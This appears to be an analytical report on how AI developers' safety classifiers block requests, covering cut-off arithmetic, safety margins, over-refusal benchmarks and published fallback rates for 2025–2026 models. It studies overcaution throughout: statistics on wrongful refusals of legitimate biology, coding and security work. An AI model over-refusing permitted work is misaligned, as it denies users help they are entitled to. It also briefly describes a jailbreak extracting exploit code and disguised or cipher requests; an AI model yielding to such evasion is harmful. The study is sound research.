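Nobody can calculate *L* with any confidence. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was "not currently feasible" to make confident quantitative statements about the expected damage from a catastrophe of this kind. The formula is more useful for working out what a cut-off implies. A developer that blocks every request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful treats one harmful answer as about 1,000 times as bad as one wrongful block. That ratio is easy to defend when the potential harm is a pandemic, but much harder when it is a minor security flaw.

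The calculation also requires real probabilities, which a classifier's raw scores usually are not. Harmful examples are far more common in the training data than in real traffic, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a very small chance of harm. Developers have to check the scores against ordinary conversations, and the WildChat limits are a rough version of this check.

### Why refusals need not rise

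The example changed only *L*, but *c* should rise too, because users lose more when a developer withholds a better model. If the stronger model is ten times as dangerous and a wrongful block also does ten times as much harm, the cut-off stays at 0.1 percent. *c* probably changes little for a pupil with a homework question, since the old model could already answer it, but it might rise a great deal for someone developing a drug. A single cut-off for everyone can't reflect this difference.

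With a fallback, users still get an answer from an older model, so a wrongful block loses them only the difference in quality between the two models. An attacker also gets an answer, so blocking prevents only the extra harm that the newer model would have done. Suppose the fallback cuts *c* from 1 to 0.2. If the older model's answer would do 1,000 units of harm and the newer one's 10,000, blocking prevents 9,000 units, and the cut-off falls from 0.01 percent to about 0.002 percent. The developer should then divert more requests than it would have refused outright. But if the older model is nearly as dangerous and blocking prevents only 100 units, the cut-off rises to about 0.2 percent. A fallback therefore makes sense only if the older model is clearly weaker in the field concerned, which may be why Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and the older Opus 4.8 for hacking.

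Better classifiers can also reduce refusals, even when the cut-off falls. If nearly all harmless requests score close to zero and nearly all harmful ones score high, the developer can lower the cut-off a long way without affecting many people. Replacing the 44 percent prototype with the 1.74 percent version reduced refusals and made attacks harder, as did switching to the exchange classifier. Developers build these classifiers from their own language models, so the progress that makes a new model more dangerous also improves the classifiers that filter it.

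This has a limit, because legitimate and criminal users can send the same request. A hospital security team and a criminal might both ask for a working exploit for the same flaw, in the same words. Anthropic says that penetration testing, where a company hires someone to attack its own systems, differs from crime in who does it and who authorised it. A classifier can't reliably determine that from the text alone, however good it is.

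### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless exchanges if harmful ones are rare. For example, if ten in a million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest would flag about 500 harmless exchanges and nine or ten harmful ones. These rates resemble Anthropic's published figures, but the number of harmful exchanges is invented.

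The classifier catches nine or ten harmful exchanges, but it also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones, or 0.05 percent. At the prototype's refusal rate, about 440,000 would have been wrongly flagged. Only about one in fifty exchanges the classifier flags is harmful, so a single flag is little evidence that a user is dangerous. Even if a better classifier made a tenth as many wrongful flags, it would still make about 50 for every nine or ten correct ones.

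The filter is still worth having if a harmful answer is more than about 53 times as bad as a wrongful block. With *c* at 1 and *L* at 1,000, the 500 false alarms do 500 units of harm, and catching the harmful exchanges prevents about 9,500.

But a filter can be worthwhile overall and still block too much. Suppose a slightly higher cut-off would spare 250 of the 500 harmless users and let through one more harmful exchange in every ten million. Per million exchanges, the change would prevent 250 units of harm and add 100, so the developer should make it. A company that defends its filter by pointing to the catastrophes it may prevent and a user who complains about a blocked question could both be right, because the company is arguing about the whole filter and the user is usually arguing about requests just past the cut-off.

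### Wider scope, lower cut-off or larger margin

A developer may block more requests because it has forbidden more kinds of content, lowered the cut-off for blocking, or widened its safety margin. Users see the same notice in each case, but the remedies differ.

Anthropic's classifiers have come to cover a much wider range of content. The Opus 4 classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Four months later, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* still described a "narrow category" of content, but it now included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with much broader filters. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifier to block offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance, writing exploits and moving from one compromised machine to another.

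Anthropic later explained that it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems, which help attackers much more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual-use requests**, such as penetration testing and developing exploits. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users.
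- **Low-risk dual-use requests**, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of its safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, installing security updates and analysing logs. Any block here is a mistake or a result of the safety margin.

Asking Fable 5 to search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find falls in the high-risk group and is forbidden. If many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic prefers to allow the request so that defenders can fix it. More requests are therefore forbidden when a developer moves ahead of its rivals, and fewer should be when they catch up, even if its own model stays the same.

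When a penetration tester asks Fable 5 for an exploit and gets an answer from a weaker model instead, the system is working as Anthropic intended. This isn't an over-refusal, and a more accurate classifier would only block the tester more reliably. For the stronger model to answer, Anthropic would have to change the policy or verify the tester's identity.

Lowering a classifier's cut-off makes it block requests on weaker evidence that they belong on the list of restricted uses, without changing the list itself. A more accurate classifier does reduce the number of requests wrongly blocked this way. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has lowered the cut-off or lengthened the list, because developers don't usually publish their cut-offs.

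### The safety margin

The formula for the cut-off takes *p* as given, but attackers disguise their requests to make *p* look smaller than it is. If a request with a 5 percent chance of being harmful looks like one with a 0.02 percent chance, a cut-off of 0.1 percent won't block it. The safety margin stops some of these requests because it also covers those that appear somewhat safer than the cut-off.

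The 2025 classifiers' instructions treated any attempt to teach the model a cipher or an invented language as harmful, whatever the content. The classifiers would have flagged both someone inventing a language for a novel and an attacker trying to hide a request for a nerve agent.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, so a cybersecurity request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage when a jailbreak works. A weak jailbreak may get an attacker just inside the blocked area, where the requests are mostly harmless.

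Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same things, and concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin and provided no special capability. The US government nevertheless placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the report. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone.

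Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Refusals rose because a jailbreak can alarm a government even if it hardly matters in itself. The model was no more capable than before, and if Anthropic's tests were right, *L* was close to zero for this behaviour.

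In biology, the safety margin later moved the other way. Anthropic published a diagram in August 2026 that arranges requests from left to right as clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The very likely benign requests are the safety margin. A vertical line marks the classifier's boundary, and the system sends everything to the right of it to Opus 5.

At launch, the boundary was far to the left, so the classifier blocked the orange and red areas along with a wide strip of green. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. This moved the boundary right and produced the 85 percent drop in biology fallbacks.

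The boundary still lies to the left of the orange area. A patient who wants help understanding a blood test should now get an answer from Fable 5, because only the margin was blocking the request. A virologist's request falls in the orange area, so narrowing the margin further won't get it to Fable 5. The company plans to offer such researchers verified access instead.

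## How are wrongful refusals measured?

Anthropic measured the 85 percent drop in biology fallbacks with its own tests, and different test requests could have produced a very different figure. Researchers mostly either write harmless prompts that look dangerous and count how many a model refuses, or count the refusals in a sample of real conversations. Test prompts let outsiders compare models, but they greatly overstate how often ordinary users are refused. Real conversations give a more realistic rate, but outsiders rarely have access to recent ones, and some of the refusals in them are justified.

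Both methods require someone to decide which refusals were wrong. When Fable 5 refuses to write an exploit for a penetration tester, Anthropic doesn't count that as an over-refusal, but a researcher who considers the request harmless would.

### Prompts that only look dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten kinds of misunderstanding. Examples include where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so the researchers also made 200 unsafe questions by changing a few words in the safe ones. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

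With Meta's original safety instructions, Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright and another 21.6 percent in part. Without them, it refused 14 percent outright and 15.6 percent in part. The researchers concluded that models were reacting to single words such as "kill" instead of the whole sentence. They also warned that a good score proves little, because the questions are short, in English and never part of a longer conversation.

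In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and hate. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and 80,000 passed. The researchers estimated that a little under 2 percent of these were actually harmful.

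Newer models refused few of the 80,000 prompts, so the researchers also made a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, from prompts that several leading models of the time had refused. Harmful prompts that the vote missed are probably more common in this set, because models are right to refuse them.

For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write harmless prompts that looked harmful and a second judge whether they were dangerous. The first model used the second's feedback to make the prompts more convincing. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it. Human annotators then selected about 1,100 prompts for a test set, choosing those that a model could answer safely given enough context. But the prompt may not supply that context, so some of these refusals are easier to defend than refusing a plainly harmless question, such as where to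 buy a soft drink.

The measured refusal rate can vary more than sixfold depending on the test. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same group of models on all three tests, the models refused an average of 6.2 percent of prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1 percent in XSTest and 40.5 percent in FalseReject.

### Results for current models

The most detailed recent comparison is in an appendix to Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In August 2026 Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The test sets' creators had labelled 5,914 of the prompts harmless, and the rest were controversial or harmful. Two judge models, neither from the same company as the model being tested, assessed each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only when both classified it as one.

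The table shows the results for the three tests above and for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse.

| Test set | Opus 5: classifier blocked | Opus 5: model refused | Other five models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4–2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0–32.8% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2–45.2% |
| HarmBench | 34.6% | 59.7% | 71.2–98.4% |

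XSTest no longer distinguishes these models, because they all answer nearly all of its safe prompts. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject still do, but both consist of prompts that earlier models refused, so a new model may score better partly because it makes different mistakes from those models. FalseReject also comes with 15,000 training examples, and training on them may improve a model's score more than its everyday behaviour.

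Jordan recorded separately whether the provider's classifier or the model rejected a prompt. Claude Opus 5's classifier blocked 794 prompts, or 10.4 percent of all prompts, and the model refused 790 of those that got through. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 were labeled harmless, which is 8.7 percent of all harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none from an input classifier.

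On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models. When classifier blocks are also counted, it had the third-highest refusal rate, at 23.6 percent. Leaving out the blocks also distorts the results for harmful prompts. Opus 5 and its classifier together stopped about 94 percent of HarmBench's requests, but counting only written refusals makes Opus 5 look like the model most likely to help with them.

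These figures don't measure how often models wrongly refuse requests in everyday use. People who use Opus 5 for email and homework have less than a quarter of their requests refused, because they rarely write prompts like those in OR-Bench-Hard. The figures are also of little use for estimating how often biologists are wrongly refused, since the test covers subjects unrelated to weapons, such as hate and privacy.

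### Telling good judgement from caution

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology alone. It uses 47 tasks, mostly in protein design, each written in three versions. In the first version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the second, it comes from a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis, and in the third, it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Only the target changes between versions, so a difference in refusals should come from the target.

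Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly, because a model that refuses everything would come first. They instead subtract each model's refusal rate for the ordinary proteins from its rate for the most dangerous ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals.

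The measure counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as a success, even though these prompts are dual-use requests written as legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds to a staphylococcal toxin, which could be a first step towards a treatment. A model can therefore score well by reliably refusing scientists who work on dangerous organisms. The researchers also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts but kept them separate from the main score.

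Signal detection theory offers another way to separate a model's judgement from its caution. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that accept images. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bar for refusing = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

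where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes about 1.64. A lower bar means more refusals.

Suppose one model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 80 percent and 5 percent. Both separate harmful from harmless requests equally well, with a discrimination of about 2.49, even though the first looks safer and the second more helpful. They differ only in the bar for refusing, which is −0.40 for the first and +0.40 for the second. A developer could give either model the other's refusal rates by moving a cut-off, but would need a better model or classifier to reduce both kinds of error.

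### What counts as a refusal

The easiest way to score replies is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When Röttger and colleagues tried this, the search marked GPT-4 as refusing to explain how to dispose of a dead hamster, because the reply began with condolences. When they read the replies themselves, they found that GPT-4 had fully or partly refused 8.4 percent of the safe questions. Phrase matching had put the figure at 13.2 percent.

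Phrase matching can both overcount and miss refusals. Jordan found that it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent from the two judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, phrase matching found 7.0 percent and the judges found 11.5 percent, because the model tends to decline more conversationally.

The 11.5 percent figure excludes the prompts that the classifier blocked. With those included, Opus 5 turned away 20.7 percent of all prompts, almost exactly the same share as GPT-5 mini. So GPT-5 mini refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5 according to phrase matching, nearly twice as often according to the judges, and about equally often when the classifier's blocks are counted as refusals.

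Model judges make mistakes too. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, mostly difficult cases. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and Jordan's label matched theirs on 81 of those 89. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it an answer.

Partial answers are harder to measure because there is no agreed way to count them. Across all the models in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of replies were direct or indirect refusals. The figure rose to 47.3 percent when they added replies that left out something substantial and a few that were empty or off-topic. In the FalseReject test, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5 percent of the prompts, but its success rate rose to 99.7 percent when Zhang and colleagues counted cautious partial answers as successes. A biologist who gets a protocol with the key step missing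 would probably prefer the stricter count, which treats partial answers as failures.

### Samples of real traffic

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 prompts from the WildChat logs to represent everyday traffic. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3 percent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3 percent. The sample is tidier than real use because Beam's developers kept only single English prompts and removed duplicates. WildChat's creators had already removed toxic prompts, but some harmful ones may remain, so the ideal refusal rate isn't necessarily zero, and its exact value is unknown.

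The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's figure of 0.05 percent for its newer classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and counting everything it would have refused, harmful or not. Wrongful refusals can't have exceeded 0.05 percent of that traffic, though they probably made up most of the refusals counted.

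Measuring a rate this low takes a lot of data. A sample of 5,000 exchanges would contain two or three blocks, too few to tell a good classifier from one twice as strict. To estimate the rate to within about 20 percent, a researcher needs roughly 100 blocks, which takes about 200,000 exchanges. Almost nobody except developers has that much traffic.

Traffic samples also miss the requests that people have stopped making. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used older chat logs to compare nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 conversation groups with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. A virologist who gives up on a model after a week of blocks no longer adds to its refusal rate, so the rate can fall even if the classifier hasn't improved.

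### From exchanges to sessions

Cunningham and colleagues counted refused queries. The 0.38 percent rate that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 was for conversations, each of which could contain many queries. The later paper compares the two rates directly even though they have different units.

If a classifier blocks a share *r* of exchanges, and each block is independent of the others, the share of sessions with at least one block is

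1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of exchanges in a session. The table gives some examples.

| Exchanges in the session | Sessions with a block, if 0.05% of exchanges are blocked | Sessions with a block, if 0.38% of exchanges are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 53% |

A rate that looks negligible for a single question can be a nuisance in a long session, such as when an AI agent spends an afternoon on a large program. If the 2025 figure were a rate per exchange, which it is not, one in seven 40-exchange sessions would have at least one block.

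If conversations in the 2025 sample averaged five exchanges, which is a guess, an increase of 0.38 percent per conversation would correspond to about 0.076 percent per exchange. That is close to the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. So part of the apparent improvement from 0.38 to 0.05 percent may come from measuring per exchange instead of per conversation.

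### Why averages hide the burden

Blocks aren't independent, because someone who asks about viruses today will probably ask about them tomorrow. A single virology paper attached to a conversation can also set off the classifiers several times. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, Kireyev found that 78 percent of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so one unmet need can appear in the logs as several refusals.

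Suppose 1,000 people each have a session of 40 exchanges, and a classifier blocks 20 of the 40,000 exchanges, or 0.05 percent. If the blocks fall at random, about 20 people see one. If all the blocks instead fall on ten virologists in the group, the virologists lose 5 percent of their exchanges, and eight or nine of them see at least one block. The average is 0.05 percent in both cases, and fewer sessions have a block in the second, so a developer that looked only at these two measures would think the second case no worse than the first.

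Results are also less certain than they look when the same users contribute several conversations. Kireyev's GPT-3.5 group had nearly 30,000 conversations from about 10,000 users. Allowing for repeat users made the margin of error on the effect of a refusal 6.55 times as wide, as if there had been only about 700 independent conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found refusals in 36.0 percent of the GPT-3.5 conversations in its sample, compared with 27.2 percent for GPT-4. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis grouped conversations from the same internet address.

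### What a comparable figure needs

For readers to compare one developer's refusal rate with another's, each would have to publish:

- The denominator, meaning whether the rate is a share of exchanges, conversations or users, and which ones the developer left out. In the tests behind *BioFirewall* (2026), models had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to look at 37 of the 100 harmless ones, and these dropped out of its false-positive rate. It could have scored a perfect zero on the rest while leaving more than a third of the harmless sequences unscreened.
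- Who decided that the requests were harmless, and by what standard. A company that applies its own policy will find fewer wrongful refusals than a panel of virologists would. If nobody checked, the figure is a rate of all refusals and not of wrongful ones.
- Which layer refused. The developer should give separate figures for the classifier and the model, as Jordan did, because improving one won't fix the other. It should also give the total, since a user gets no answer in either case.
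- Whether fallbacks count, and for how long. If Anthropic's system switches to an older model at the fifth of 40 exchanges and the user doesn't switch back, a count of blocks records one event, although the weaker model writes 36 of the 40 answers.
- Results by field. Even with the same models, refusals depend heavily on the task. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 older open-weight models three harmless labelling tasks while asking them to play people of various backgrounds. On average the models refused 1.4 percent of the logic questions, 5.6 percent of requests to rate politeness and 14.7 percent of requests to rate offensiveness.

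For capability-based safeguards, the most useful breakdown of refusal rates would separate virology, toxicology, chemistry and security work from everything else. These fields have so few users that even a very high refusal rate among them would barely change the overall average.

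## How often have requests been blocked as models crossed thresholds?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. By September, Anthropic had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent and cybersecurity interventions by about 60 percent, but it still sent requests for professional virology and exploit writing to weaker models. OpenAI has treated one model as High and another as Critical in cybersecurity. In both announcements, it warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work but gave no rate.

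These figures use different units, and several are percentage reductions rather than rates. They still allow a partial test of whether refusals increase with model capability, because Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers twice while the model stayed the same.

### Fable 5 at launch

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it doubted this was still enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with high-risk research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Fable 5's underlying model and its close relatives predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. The models beat specialised protein software without any training for the task, and someone designing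 a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. It did the same with offensive hacking requests and suspected distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Fable 5 made no progress with the classifiers on, although the testers weren't trying to get around them.

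In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, but it still expected many false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks for harmless requests to decline. So Anthropic was already planning to loosen the safeguards before most users had tried the model.

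### What "fewer than 5 percent" means

The figure covers every session with at least one fallback, mistaken or not. Anthropic published it on launch day, so the data presumably came from testers and early customers, who may have asked about different things than the public did later.

Anthropic's upper limit of 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions also can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent of exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If Fable 5 sessions averaged ten exchanges and fallbacks occurred at random, 5 percent of sessions would be about 0.5 percent of exchanges, ten times the Sonnet rate. With 40 exchanges per session, it would be about 0.13 percent, two and a half times the Sonnet rate. The real gap may be smaller because Anthropic gave only an upper limit.

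The average meant little for biologists, because Anthropic was deliberately diverting most biology requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, described the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback as "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) said that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users reported harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

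Security workers had similar complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later published its four categories of cybersecurity requests and listed incident response as benign. By that standard, at least some of these fallbacks were either mistakes or part of the safety margin. Complaints like these show what kinds of harmless work the safeguards interrupted, but not how often.

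The number of fallbacks users saw could also change for reasons unrelated to strictness. At launch, Anthropic secretly limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. After an outcry, it began showing these cases as ordinary fallbacks, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. Users would then have seen more fallbacks even if the safeguards affected the same requests as before.

### Two changes to the same model

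Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier, but Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless coding requests it would flag. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) described developers' reactions as mixed.

The 7 August update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own tests. The updated classifier still blocked dual-use and harmful requests, so nearly all of the reduction should have come from requests that the company now considered safe to answer. If the new classifier caught dangerous requests as reliably as the old one, and people asked the same kinds of questions, at least 85 percent of the biology fallbacks before the update were for harmless requests.

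Some of the blocking was deliberate, to leave a safety margin at launch. But after several weeks of work on the classifier, most of the people Anthropic had been sending to a weaker model could use Fable 5.

The reduction in total fallbacks would have varied by product. An 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by 68 percent on a chat service where biology caused 80 percent of fallbacks, but by only 8.5 percent on a coding service where biology caused 10 percent.

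A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85 percent figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, not to biology fallbacks as a whole. The two descriptions are close only if elementary questions made up most of the fallbacks. The later description is more informative for working scientists because it makes clear that their requests aren't included. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

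The fallback model for biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. A virologist whom the classifiers blocked as often in August as in June would therefore still have received better answers.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and new ones for cybersecurity. It described the cybersecurity improvement both as 60 percent fewer false positives and as around 60 percent fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool.

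Cutting false positives by 60 percent reduces total interventions by less than 60 percent if the safeguards still catch the same correct cases. For example, if the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 80 of them wrongly, the cut would leave 32 wrongful interventions and 20 correct ones, a total drop of 48 percent. To cut all interventions by 60 percent while still catching the 20 correct cases, Anthropic would have to reduce false positives by 75 percent.

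Part of the drop came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. Because the new rules allow some requests that were correctly blocked under the old ones, interventions could fall even if the classifier were no more accurate.

Anthropic's announcement compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by then presumably included the stricter July classifier. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the July increase, but if that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to, say, 150, a 60 percent cut would bring them down to 60, only 40 percent below the launch level.

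Better evidence comes from a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions, such as those spent fixing known flaws. It then compared how often different models' safeguards would block this work. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

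The classifier had probably become better at recognising harmless requests. A change in users can't explain the result, because every model received the same traffic. The new rule on vulnerabilities can't explain it either, because Anthropic had always meant to allow defensive work of this kind. However, a language model labelled which sessions were defensive, so labelling errors could have affected the measured rates.

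Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with greater hacking ability. Fable 5.1's safeguards also interfered with some tests of general ability. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model uses a computer, it scored zero on every task where they intervened.

The model itself caused almost none of this friction. Anthropic tested several models without their classifiers on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused 0 percent, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent, Opus 5 refused 0.09 percent and the smaller Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54 percent. Fable 5.1, the most capable of these models, was therefore the least likely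 to refuse a harmless request by itself, even though its classifiers were stricter than those on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. It also warned that the monitors might occasionally flag work unrelated to security.

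OpenAI ran some of its safety checks on whole accounts, so a developer who triggered one could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex until they joined a programme for verified users. If ten developers out of 100,000 were flagged by mistake, only a tiny share of traffic would be diverted, but those ten would lose the better model entirely. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would make a false alarm much less disruptive.

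Astra's Critical rating in September affected the product more directly. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI was being especially cautious with the release after the Hugging Face incident. Ordinary users could use the new model, but not all of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI had warned of extra friction at launch, yet it also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both could be true if the model refused fewer harmless requests while the safeguards around it blocked more, as with Fable 5.1. Without separate rates for the model and its safeguards, users can't tell whether they were better or worse off overall. Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate in tests of cyber jailbreaks doesn't show how often harmless requests were blocked, because it measures resistance to attacks.

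In November, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for Critical capabilities in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Finding out whether OpenAI loosened its safeguards between the two Astra models would require testing both sets of safeguards on the same harmless security requests, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and 5.1.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the main figures in order. The falls of 85 and 60 percent are relative to earlier levels, so they can't be compared with the 5 percent of sessions reported at Fable 5's launch.

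| Date and model | Capability finding | What the safeguards blocked | Published rate | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 protections in place | Content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% | Exchanges | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Suspicious cyber activity | No number, only "very small" | Share of traffic | OpenAI |
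| 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | Substantial risk of uplift in biology and cybersecurity | Most biology and chemistry, offensive hacking, distillation | Under 5% | Sessions | Anthropic |
| 1 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 | Same model | More cybersecurity requests, including some harmless coding | No rate given | None | Anthropic |
| 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 | Same model | Dual-use biology, with a smaller safety margin | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks | Anthropic |
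| 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 | Lower biology threshold met, higher one not; lower cyber tier | Same biology as in August; source-code vulnerability searches now allowed | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Anthropic |
| 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Advanced cyber features | No rate given at launch | None | OpenAI |

### What caused the changes

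Anthropic's formal capability findings explain little of this record. The ASL-3 protections began with Opus 4 in May 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, had reached the lower biology threshold but not the higher one. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than the model behind Fable 5, so Fable 5 had presumably not reached the higher threshold either.

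If so, Anthropic went from blocking a narrow set of weapons questions to blocking almost all biology without a model crossing a new biology threshold. Similarly, it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking, but considered the model's test results strong enough to justify extra protections. The company was responding to growing capability within a level. Its thresholds are broad enough that two models in the same category can have very different safeguards.

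More detailed test results better match the changes in what Anthropic blocked. In one test, models searched 228 open-source projects for unknown flaws and tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found flaws in roughly 80 percent of trials, but Mythos 5.1 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In another test, on Firefox, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4 percent.

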